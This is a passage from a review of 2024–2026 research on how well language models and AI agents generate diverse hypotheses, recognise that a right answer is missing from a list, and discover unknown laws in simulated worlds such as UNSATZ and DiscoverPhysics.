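HypoSpace tested models from 2024 and 2025. The closest test of current models uses problems with many correct solutions instead of many explanations. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on tasks such as colouring a graph or choosing ingredients under constraints. Each model answered every problem eight times without seeing its earlier answers. In four of the five kinds of task, at the hardest level tested, every model solved at least 99.4% of the problems but averaged only 1.35 to 1.79 different solutions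 per problem.

GPT-5.6 Sol also answered some of the problems 512 times each. At the hardest level, it found an average of 1.72 colourings per graph and 1.34 solutions per Python problem, although the Python problems had about 355 known solutions on average. Going from 256 to 512 answers added at most 0.27 colourings per graph at any level. The bound predicts this behaviour for a sampler that strongly favours one or two answers, and the draws here were in fact independent.

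But the task was to solve the problem, and a correct solution is no worse for being the usual one. The results show what to expect from running an agent several times with the same prompt, not how many solutions the model could list if asked for all of them. Training can narrow the range further. In *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two small Qwen models trained to match their own most common answer recovered only about 9% of the valid block structures in HypoSpace.

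*Searching for What Matters* (2026) comes closer to measuring coverage in a realistic investigation. An agent gets a table with millions of rows and more than 50 variables and has to find what drives an outcome, such as whether customers leave. The researchers planted 351 mechanisms across 15 of these tables. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, the coding agent Claude Code found 39% of them and the researchers' own agent found 51%. All the planted mechanisms are true at once, so the agent has to find many causes rather than list rival explanations of one effect.

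The researchers' agent missed 172 mechanisms. In 53 cases, it did not identify the relevant variable. In 87, it found the variable but got the structure wrong, for example by missing that an effect starts only above a threshold. In the other 32, only the size of the effect was wrong. The agent's final list therefore lacked the true structure in 140 cases, although the agent may have considered and rejected some of these structures.

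### Scoring a set without a complete list

GEAR, the test by He and colleagues, does not need a list of valid hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that turns an input into an output. If the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give 1, then "reverse the digits", "divide the number by itself" and "always answer 1" all fit. GEAR first checks that a program is consistent, meaning it reproduces every observation. It then measures generalisability, the share of a fixed set of test inputs for which the program gives an answer. Dividing a number by itself, for example, gives no answer for 0.

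Diversity depends on how much the programs' predictions differ. If the test inputs are 10, 12 and 20, reversing the digits gives 1, 21 and 2, while the other two programs give 1 every time. The first diversity measure, γ, is the average number of different predictions per input, here (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.67. The second, β, takes the fraction of each pair's different predictions that both programs make, subtracts it from 1, and averages the results. Reversal shares one prediction out of five with each of the other programs, so those pairs score 0.8. The other two programs agree on every input, so their pair scores 0, and the average over the three pairs is 0.53. GEAR's diversity measures don't count two formulas as different if they make the same predictions, whereas HypoSpace can count them as separate hypotheses.

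He and colleagues had nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, propose programs for 1,500 problems. A model continued until three of its programs had failed to run, contradicted an observation, or mostly repeated earlier predictions. Only 35% of the 50,340 proposed programs were consistent, and most of the others contradicted an observation the model had been shown. Among the open models, size had little to do with diversity. For example, Llama 3.3 70B had a lower β than Gemma 2 9B.

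He and colleagues estimate that a test with a single reference answer would mark about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses wrong. They also found that hypotheses with higher GEAR scores were usually more likely to fit hidden observations. This is partly because they scored each candidate against earlier hypotheses that had all failed on the hidden observations, so a candidate that disagreed with those had a better chance of fitting. GEAR also cannot measure coverage, the share of valid hypotheses a model proposes, because that would require a complete list of them.

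### Do different models overlook the same explanations?

If two models each miss the true explanation in 40% of cases and their misses are independent, both miss it in only 16% of cases, but the figure stays at 40% if they miss the same explanations.

On the hardest Boolean puzzles in HypoSpace, all seven models, from six developers, missed every valid expression with four or five operators, so pooling their proposals would not have recovered any of them. The table of recovery rates doesn't show how much the models' omissions overlapped among the simpler expressions, but Chen and colleagues' method could, because it records which valid hypotheses each model found.

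There is evidence that models propose similar scientific hypotheses. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses that would extend about a hundred published papers. They estimated the effective number of distinct hypotheses, a measure that counts near-duplicates as little more than one. For the materials science papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6. For the biology papers, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. The estimate may understate the real differences because it relies on text similarity, and hypotheses about the same paper share much of their vocabulary. It also covers only the hypotheses the models proposed, so it doesn't show which good ones they all missed.

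Combining models helped slightly in d'Aliberti and colleagues' test, where a program could tell exactly whether two solutions differed. They compared eight answers from one model with four answers from each of two models. All 21 mixed pairs found more solutions than the average of their two members, but by only 0.12 to 0.27 solutions per problem. Just ten pairs found more than their better member did alone.

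Models also make similar mistakes when choosing between given answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

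Voting is a poor way to use an ensemble against missing hypotheses, because it discards any explanation that only one model has thought of. At least one of the 15 models chose the right answer on 98.4% of the legal questions, but this doesn't show that keeping every proposal would solve the problem. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

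## Can a model tell that the right answer is not on the list?

A model that never thinks of the true explanation can still avoid a false conclusion if it notices that none of its candidates is right. To test this, researchers take a multiple-choice question and replace the correct option with "none of the above". They also need to offer "none of the above" on lists that still contain the correct option, because otherwise a program that always gave that answer would score perfectly. A model can recognise a missing answer only to the extent that it rejects lists without the correct option more often than lists with it.

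"None of the above" is a catch-all that predicts nothing specific, so to choose it, the model has to find fault with every listed option or think of a better answer itself.

### Sixty-eight medical questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions based on the US medical licensing exam and replaced each right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the new versions and confirmed that this was the correct choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these questions, writing out their reasoning each time.

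| Model | Right, original | Right, answer replaced | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (92.6%) | 57 (83.8%) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (92.6%) | 40 (58.8%) | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (80.9%) | 29 (42.6%) | 38.2 |

DeepSeek got 11 of the 68 questions wrong and Llama got 39 wrong. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reported six and 26 errors, but those figures are the drops in the number of correct answers.

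Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. But "None of the other answers" was never a wrong option in this test, so the results can't show whether those two models were better at noticing that the right answer was missing or just more likely to reject a list.

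*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions on 57 subjects, with "none of the above" replacing either the right answer or a wrong option. When it replaced the right answer, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When it replaced a wrong option, the models scored about as well as on the original questions. So these models seldom rejected a list that contained the right answer, and their main error was choosing one of the other options when none of them was right.

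Newer models still make this error. In *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" in only about half of a set of difficult clinical cases where the right answer was missing. This result probably overstates the problem, because the cases ask what the doctor should do next, and the second-best step may be defensible when the best one isn't listed. A clinician working with Bedi and colleagues confirmed only 68 of 100 altered questions, and Guo and colleagues describe no similar check.

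### Rheumatology cases with the diagnosis left out

In October 2026, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*) gave models 70 case descriptions, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses and an option for "none of the above". The list included the right diagnosis in 52 cases and omitted it in 18. The table shows how often four of the systems chose "none of the above".

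| System | Diagnosis absent | Diagnosis present | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 of 18 (22%) | 0 of 52 (0%) | +22 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 3 of 18 (17%) | 2 of 52 (4%) | +13 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | 0 of 18 (0%) | 0 of 52 (0%) | 0 |
| Laya | 9 of 18 (50%) | 32 of 52 (62%) | −12 |

Laya, a small open model that picks from given options, correctly rejected the most lists. But it rejected lists with the right diagnosis even more often, so its rejections are not evidence that the right diagnosis is missing. GPT-6 Luna failed to reject 14 of the 18 lists that lacked the right diagnosis, but its four rejections were all correct. Four lists picked at random from the 70 would all lack the right diagnosis only about once in 300 tries.

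GPT-6 Sol was the most accurate model in the study and never chose "none of the above", but 18 cases are too few to prove that it never would. A model that chose it in 15% of cases would still have about a one in twenty chance of never choosing it in 18.

The candidate diagnoses came from AI systems in an earlier test, and the 18 cases are those for which no system had proposed the right one. They are probably harder than the other 52, and GPT-6 Sol may not have known the right diagnosis either. The prompt also asked for "the most likely diagnosis", so a model that assigned a 40% probability to a listed disease and 30% to "none of the above" would have been correct to name the disease.

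GPT-6 Sol's confidence varied more than its choices did. When the list had no "none of the above" option, the model gave its answer a probability of at least 90% in 23 of the 52 cases where the list included the right diagnosis, but in only one of the 18 where it didn't. The difference may exist only because those 18 cases were harder. Still, someone using the model would have learned more from its low confidence than from the option it chose.

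### Plausible wrong options

*Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that take both images and text on tasks such as identifying the disease on a photographed leaf. In 30% of the multiple-choice questions, the right answer was missing, so "none of the above" was correct. The wrong options came either from the same dataset, such as other diseases of the same crop, or from other datasets, such as diseases of a different crop.

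When the wrong options came from the same dataset and were therefore plausible, the models chose one of them in 32% to 60% of the questions that had no right answer listed. Five of the eight models did so more often than they chose "none of the above". They could also answer "I don't know", but rarely did.

When the options were less plausible, the models mainly became more willing to reject any list, whether or not it contained the right answer. Gemma 4 31B's rate of correct rejections rose from 45.5% to 62.3%, but its rate of false rejections also rose, from 15.4% to 28.0%, so the difference between the two grew by only about 4 points. Across the eight models, this difference grew by 1 to 8 points for six and shrank for the other two. Investigators usually list causes because they seem plausible, so the results with plausible options are the better guide to how a model would judge such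 a list.

The reliability of a rejection also depends on how often lists lack the answer. With plausible options, Muse-Glimmer 30B rejected 62.4% of lists without the answer and 29.5% of lists with it. If 30% of lists lack the answer, about 48% of its rejections are correct. If only 10% do, about 19% are correct.

Many of these errors may occur because the model can't recognise the disease in the image, and so has little chance of detecting that its name is missing from the list. When Ranario and colleagues asked about the same images without a list, the best model named the right class only 35.6% of the time.

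### Do models avoid an answer that is rarely right?

Exams nearly always list the right answer. Tam and colleagues found "none of the above" among the options in only 2.5% of MMLU questions. A model trained on such material may learn that "none of the above" is usually wrong, and so choose the least bad of the other options even when it rates them all as poor. Students may make the same assumption, which is sensible in an exam. Tam and colleagues cite a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which average exam scores fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

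The wording of the option affects how often models choose it, which suggests that they avoid certain answers to some extent. In Guo and colleagues' difficult cases, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. But these answers also differ in meaning, since a model that has ruled out every listed answer has no reason to choose "I don't know".

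*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) tested the effect of expectations more directly. The study took mathematics questions that a model had answered correctly in every repeated run, removed the right option and let the model abstain. When the prompt only stated a penalty for wrong answers, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option in 31.2% of cases. When the prompt told it to abstain if no option was valid, the figure fell to 9.1%. Much of this model's failure therefore came from the lack of a warning that the answer might be missing.

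Even with the warning, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. Expectations explain these errors less well, because a model that can solve a mathematics problem can check whether its result is on the list.

The models don't seem to have been taking calculated gambles either. A right answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned nothing. If p is the chance that a guess is right, guessing raises the expected score when 4p − (1 − p) > 0, or when p is above 20%. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.5 to 2 points moves this threshold from 11% to 33%, but the error rates hardly changed (GPT-5-mini's were 13.1% and 13.2%). Kim and Jung do not report how often models abstained when the right answer was listed, so the warning may also have caused unnecessary abstentions.

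Another way to change a model's expectations is to show it cases in which "none of the above" is right. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) put such worked examples in the prompt. No model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored above 48.5% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

Tam and colleagues instead trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on questions in which "none of the above" was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The model scored 57.7% where "none of the above" was right and 54.7% where it was wrong, compared with 28.5% and 64.1% for a version trained on ordinary questions. The gain is much larger than the loss, but this doesn't prove that the model became better at recognising a missing answer. Wrongly choosing "none of the above" lowers the score only on questions the model would otherwise have got right, so a model that had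 only become more willing to choose it could show a similar pattern.

Ranario and colleagues varied the share of questions with no right option from 10% to 50%, and the rate at which models correctly rejected all the options did not change significantly. This is little evidence about whether a model's expectations affect its answers, because the models saw each question separately and were not told the share.

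An experiment could test whether a model is reluctant to reject a list or unable to notice that the right answer is missing. Researchers would first ask the model to answer each case without a list and keep the cases it gets right. They would then remove the right answer from half of the lists and truthfully tell the model that half lack it. If the model then rejected the lists without the right answer, its earlier errors would have come from expecting the answer to be there. If it still picked wrong options in cases it had just solved, neither ignorance nor a habit learned from exams would explain the failure.

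Nobody appears to have run both controls together. Kim and Jung came closest, but they selected questions that a model could answer from a list of ten options, which is easier than answering without one. Ranario and colleagues asked for free answers about the same images but compared average scores, and did not report how often models that named the right class unaided also rejected the list.

### The car that will not start

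People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Its main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures in each branch and, on average, gave 7.8% to "all other problems".

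Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given these three a total probability of 39.0%, so the catch-all branch, "all other problems", should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. About a sixth of the missing probability moved to the catch-all, and the rest went to the branches still shown. When the other three named branches were removed instead, the catch-all reached 22.7% when it should have reached 61.1%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing.

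People may have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. Hirt and Castellan (1988) raised a different objection, that people may stretch the remaining categories to cover a missing one, such as by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. Both objections would also apply to a language model.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with language models, although it would be easy to run. Madrid-García and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol state a probability for every diagnosis and for "none of the above". One could delete a diagnosis from a list, tell the model that a random draw had decided which one to delete, and ask again in a new conversation. If the model had first given the deleted diagnosis 70% and "none of the above" 5%, it should now give "none of the above" 75%. The experiment would work even for cases that nobody has solved,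 because it only checks whether the model's two sets of probabilities are consistent.

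## Can agents discover a law whose form nobody gave them?

In most of the tests so far, researchers decided in advance what form an explanation could take. A multiple-choice test lists the answers, and in Li and colleagues' Structural Revision Environment the richer family of rules was already available. A scientist studying an unfamiliar system has to propose the form before estimating any coefficients, by deciding which quantities matter, whether some are hidden, and how they affect one another. Physicists call a trial form of this kind an ansatz.

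In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether language model agents can discover a law whose form they weren't given. They generated 80 simulated worlds in 20 domains, such as chemical reactions, networks and ecology. Each world is a short program whose equations the agent never sees. The agent gets a brief description, the names of the signals it can measure, a budget, and a list of experiments showing how much of the budget each one uses. It writes its hypotheses as programs in the same modelling language as the hidden program, so it can always write down the true law.

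A fitting program, the same for all agents, estimates the coefficients. It searches for the values that bring a hypothesis closest to all the data the agent has bought, and returns them with the training error, which measures the remaining mismatch. Fits and submissions are free, but only the last submission counts.

Ji and colleagues scored that last program on experiments the agent had never seen. Some started outside the ordinary range, some involved interventions such as holding one variable fixed, and some ran several times longer than a standard experiment. For most worlds, the score is the average prediction error divided by the signal's variation, for the group of tests where the program did worst. An agent solves the world if this score is below 0.1.

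GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models each solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 worlds without random behaviour, GPT solved 39 and Claude 31, while nine conventional methods, including programs that search for equations, together solved 14. Twenty-six of the 80 worlds were not solved by any agent.

### An ecosystem with two hidden resources

In one ecology world, the agent can measure two populations and set the rate at which nutrients flow in. It has a budget of 243 units. A standard run uses 2 units, a run with chosen starting populations uses 3, and a sudden addition to one population uses 6. Holding a population fixed uses 8, and changing the nutrient rate uses 10. A probe, which can start from a wider range of populations and last three times as long, uses 14. Reading the exact value of one hidden variable at one moment uses 15.

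The two populations never act on each other directly. Each grows on its own hidden resource, which the feed replenishes and the other population uses up. If an agent considers only laws that contain the two populations and the feed rate, all its hypotheses are false. Under such a law, the same populations at the same feed rate always grow at the same speed, but here the speed also depends on how much of each resource is left.

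GPT spent 137 units on 18 experiments and 105 on seven readings of hidden variables. A request for a hidden variable that doesn't exist returns nothing, so the model could establish that there were exactly two. It fitted programs with one resource and with two as the data came in, 32 fits in all, and submitted one program. In that program, the resources r and s change at the rates

dr/dt = A u − (h + v x + p z) r

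ds/dt = B u − (k + v x + p z) s,

where u is the feed rate, x and z are the populations, and the other letters are coefficients. The feed adds to both resources, and both populations use up both of them. That last part is wrong, since each resource has only one consumer in the true program. But the worst test error was 0.091, so GPT solved the world. The mistake may have done little harm because the fitted values of v and p were only about 0.01, which makes consumption a small part of what happens to the resources.

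Solving a world therefore means finding a law that predicts well, even if it differs from the true mechanism. Of the 230 final programs that passed, only six had the same terms as the true program, and 25 had a different number of hidden variables.

### Was the evidence or the hypothesis at fault?

An agent that fails may have chosen the wrong experiments or written the wrong program. To find out which, Ji and colleagues fitted the true program's structure to the data from each of the 490 failed attempts and ran the result on the hidden tests.

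| True structure fitted to the agent's data | Failed attempts (490) | Solved attempts (230) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes from random starting coefficients | 268 (55%) | 140 (61%) |
| Passes only from the true coefficients | 180 (37%) | 84 (37%) |
| Data do not determine the coefficients | 42 (9%) | 6 (3%) |

In 268 failures, the agent already had enough data to pass if it had written the true program. In another 180, the data determined the coefficients, but the fitter did not find them from its random starting points. An agent with the true program might still have failed in these cases unless it suggested good starting values, which the rules allow. Too little data explains at most 9% of the failures, and the agents that failed had collected data nearly as informative as that of the agents that succeeded.

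Ji and colleagues also swapped programs and data between agents, a test that does not use the true program. In worlds that GPT had solved and another agent had not, GPT's program passed in 193 of 210 cases with its coefficients refitted to the other agent's data. The other agent's program, fitted to GPT's data, passed in only 11 of 197.

So the failed programs had the wrong structure, and better data would seldom have fixed them. It is less clear whether the agents had enough evidence to find the right structure. An agent can fit the true structure with data that determine its coefficients, but to choose it over its rivals, the agent needs data that the rivals fit worse. The graph of the noon slowdown, for instance, was consistent with both a backup and a database report. Similarly, about half of the failing programs that ran in the deterministic worlds (163 of 321) reproduced the agent's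 own data fairly closely. One could settle this by comparing, for each failed attempt, how well the agent's program and the true structure fit the agent's data. If the true structure fits clearly better, the evidence favoured it, and the agent either did not write it or did not recognise it.

Agents rarely submitted a good program and then replaced it with a bad one. An earlier submission passed the tests and the last one failed in only seven of the 720 attempts. This count would miss any agent that fitted a good program but never submitted it. Still, in most failures the agent seems never to have written an adequate law.

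An agent that misses a law on one attempt may find it on a later one. GPT and Claude each made two further attempts at 20 of the worlds. Where the first attempt had failed, a further one succeeded in 12 of 40 cases.

Giving an agent part of the answer helped too. Ji and colleagues built pairs of worlds that share a mechanism but otherwise have different equations. Agents that started with a correct program for the first world solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. In control worlds that lacked the mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64, so the benefit came from the shared mechanism. Agents given the program still failed in most attempts, perhaps because they had to work out the rest of the equations.

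### Knowing the variables is not enough

Hidden variables, which an agent can easily overlook because it cannot measure them, seem to explain only some of the failures. Ji and colleagues gave four agents 18 worlds a second time, with every hidden variable recorded as an extra signal. The agents succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, compared with 8 when the variables were hidden. GPT went from 5 worlds to 9, Claude from 3 to 6, and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash from 0 to 2, while Gemini 3.8 Flash solved none either way.

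The other 55 attempts failed even though the agents had more evidence than before and knew every variable. The same agents solved 45 of 60 attempts on dynamical worlds that never had a hidden variable (excluding the networks), so the worlds with hidden variables must be hard for other reasons as well. When the variables were hidden, agents that worked out how many there were did no better than the rest. Across all nine agents, 8 of the 69 final programs with the right number of hidden variables passed, as did 11 of the 93 with the wrong number.

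The agents often lacked the form of an equation. One world is a network of twelve measured nodes, with 16 arrows showing which nodes influence which. GPT and DeepSeek both found all 16 arrows. DeepSeek assumed that the influence of one node on another grows in proportion to the difference d between them. GPT used tanh(d), which levels off. The two are nearly the same for small differences, since tanh(0.2) is about 0.197, but at d = 3 the proportional rule gives 3 and tanh gives 0.995. GPT's program, which also had nonlinear terms for each node's own behaviour, had a test error of 0.094, compared with 0.97 for DeepSeek's.

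DeepSeek tried one version in which the influence levels off, then went back to the proportional rule. It had therefore considered the idea, though it may have lacked the rest of the structure it needed.

### A better fit and a worse law

The training error is the only number an agent gets about the quality of its hypothesis, and it can point the wrong way. In another ecology world, DeepSeek's first program contained a term, −0.054b³, that kept the second population b from growing too large. Its last program replaced this with a term in b² whose size depended on the feed rate. At the lowest feed rate, the new equation was

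db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b².

The right-hand side is negative when b is below 0.97 and positive when b is above it, so a small population dies out and a larger one grows without limit. In DeepSeek's runs at this feed rate, b never reached 0.97, so the unlimited growth didn't appear. Between the two programs, the training error fell by 76%, but the test error rose from 0.29 to 126. One of the hidden tests started both populations near 7.3. DeepSeek could not have run that experiment, but it could have seen the problem by working out what its equation predicts for a large population.

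DeepSeek had also used its hidden variables to model an irrelevant signal. The prompt included a warning that some signals might be uninformative, and the third signal in this world was a delayed copy of the second population. All the hidden variables in DeepSeek's four submissions reproduced that copy, and none represented a resource. Other agents made similar mistakes. In worlds with uninformative signals, agents tried to predict at least one such signal in 115 of 127 final programs.

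Of the 510 attempts with more than one submission, 235 ended with a program that predicted worse than an earlier one. In 48 of these attempts, from a subset of 44 worlds, the agent had fitted both programs to the same data. The worse program had the lower training error in 35 of the 48. Because this count includes only attempts that got worse, we can't use it to estimate how often a lower training error goes with better predictions overall.

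DeepSeek's case resembles the situation Berk's theorem describes. The data it had collected favoured one false law over another, and the favoured law did far worse than the other on the hidden tests.

### What fifty failed runs lacked

A program can predict well for the wrong reasons, so *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also requires an explanation in words. Its 22 worlds contain particles that move under unfamiliar laws. In one, the force switches between attraction and repulsion, and in another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The agent has up to 16 rounds to release test particles and observe their paths. It then submits a law, written as a Python function, and a short explanation. To pass, the agent needs a normalised prediction error below 0.1 and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for the explanation, which another language model grades using a rubric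 written by experts.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds in a single attempt and 50.0% in at least one of five attempts, compared with 21.7% and 36.4% for GPT-5.5. None of the other nine models passed more than 9.1% in five attempts. All of these models are older than the two leaders in UNSATZ.

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions. Its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, but its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model committing to a law early and then adjusting its coefficients. Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving up to the sixteenth round.

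Wiemann and colleagues examined all 50 runs in which these two models missed the prediction target on the 11 public worlds. They classified each run by the stage at which it mainly went wrong.

| Where the run went wrong | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Had the right idea but wrote the wrong code | 8 | 8 |
| Saw the relevant data but drew the wrong inference | 10 | 5 |
| Met a contradiction and did not act on it | 8 | 2 |
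| Never considered the right class of law | 3 | 5 |
| Never extracted the relevant signal from the data | 1 | 0 |

By this count, 8 runs failed because the right class of law was missing, and 10 because the model ignored a contradiction. Wiemann and colleagues also classified the same runs by the missing ability that best explained each failure. They attributed 15 runs to a failure to "consider the right kind of law", more than to any other missing ability. Both counts can be right if some models mentioned the right kind of law in their reasoning but dropped it before seriously considering it.

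That happened in a world with three kinds of particles, which act on others with strengths of 1, 3 and −2. In all ten runs, the agent submitted a law that gave every particle the same strength. In two of them, it had worked out from the data that the strengths differed, but dismissed this as overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern). These two runs are cases of wrong selection. In one of its runs, GPT-5.5 fitted four laws in a row that left about the same large error, and still did not try another kind of law.

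In the world with invisible particles, the true explanation really was missing, since no run proposed hidden sources. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could account for, and attributed it to noise and the chaotic effects of close encounters. GPT-5.5 proposed a spring-like pull towards the centre. Both models surely know that Le Verrier and Adams proposed an unseen planet, Neptune, to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, which makes the omission more surprising.

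Opus 4.7 classified the runs, some of which were its own, and worked mostly from summaries it had written, so small differences between the counts mean little. The analysis also leaves out runs in which the agent predicted well but gave a wrong explanation, and in some of those the agent may also have lacked the right law.

### Evidence that agents gather and do not use

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for ignored evidence on a larger scale. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example about which ions a solution contains.

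For a sample of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each step of the agent's written reasoning as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and marked which steps depended on which. In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief after a refutation in 26% of the runs, and in 71% it never updated a belief.

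Even a perfect investigator would score below 100% on the measure that gave 26%, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. The 26% is therefore not the share of refutations that agents respond to. Agents ignored results most often in tasks with a known procedure (82% of traces), but many outputs in those tasks need no response. The share in tasks that called for hypotheses is more relevant, and at 60% it is still high. The labels seem reliable, since they agreed with human ones 95.7% of the time on 25 traces. But the agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, all well behind the best models at the end of 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis with newer ones.

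Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines whether an agent succeeds. The model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Their comparison is too narrow to support their conclusion that better scaffolds cannot fix the problem. It included three models of very different ability but only two scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the model writes tool calls. Two similar scaffolds would account for little variance even if a different design, such as one that makes the agent record its hypotheses, helped a great deal.

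A second experiment supports their conclusion better. They gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run. In tasks with a known procedure, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. In identifying ions, working out molecular structures and planning chemical syntheses, only a nearly complete solution helped.

Newer agents also keep answers that their data no longer support. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, along with the data needed to answer them. They then edited the data files, either removing the evidence for the right answer or reversing it so that it supported a different option. Agents built on three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% without any data.

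In one question, an agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but still answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left". When the evidence had been removed, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the question could not be answered from the data, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. The test format was partly responsible, because the agents had to choose an answer. Adding an option for insufficient data cut the credit they got for such answers by more than half.

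Reversed evidence is a fairer test, since the data then support one of the listed answers. The Claude agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Keeping it can be sensible, since a biologist who knows that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells should suspect a mistake if a file shows another gene marking them. But most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Even when the reversal was biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of two cell types, the agents followed the data only 67% of the time.

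Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, and the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could analyse the data, but their prior knowledge of the genes had kept them from accepting the result. A missing hypothesis doesn't explain this failure, because the supported answer was on the list and the evidence for it was in the file.

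Prior knowledge of this kind can't explain the failures in UNSATZ, where nobody had seen the laws before. An agent that follows unfamiliar data well may still be unable to think of the law behind them.

### What does a reliable checker change?

During the same autumn, models solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. One of them concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) explains that the hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model discovered the result, which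 also has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

This is strong evidence against the idea that models can only propose explanations people have already written down. Many researchers had built on the hypothesis that no algorithm of this kind could exist, and the model found one. Why, then, do models do so much worse at finding the law of a small simulated ecosystem?

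Mathematics may suit agents partly because they can try many wrong ideas without harm, as long as they can tell that the ideas are wrong. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in which an unreleased Claude model tried 650 ideas and none worked. Asked to try again, the model coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound related to the problem. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the hypothesis itself, found with Claude, in November 2026.

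If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct idea, 500 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one, and about five on average. A model with a proof checker can discard the incorrect ideas, but a model without one has to choose among all 500 by some other means.

In UNSATZ, GPT solved an average of 12.3 of the 20 worlds per round over three rounds, but it solved 16 at least once. Claude solved 9.7 on average and 14 at least once. An agent that could run the hidden tests on its own programs would therefore have solved about four more worlds by keeping the best of its three attempts. The agents had only the training error to choose by, and it can be lower for the worse program.

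Bisht and colleagues use the same contrast to explain why they expect autonomous discovery to be easier in mathematics than in the natural sciences. A proof assistant accepts a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. In the search for new materials, a standard calculation takes hours and indicates only roughly whether a material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and researchers then have to interpret the result.

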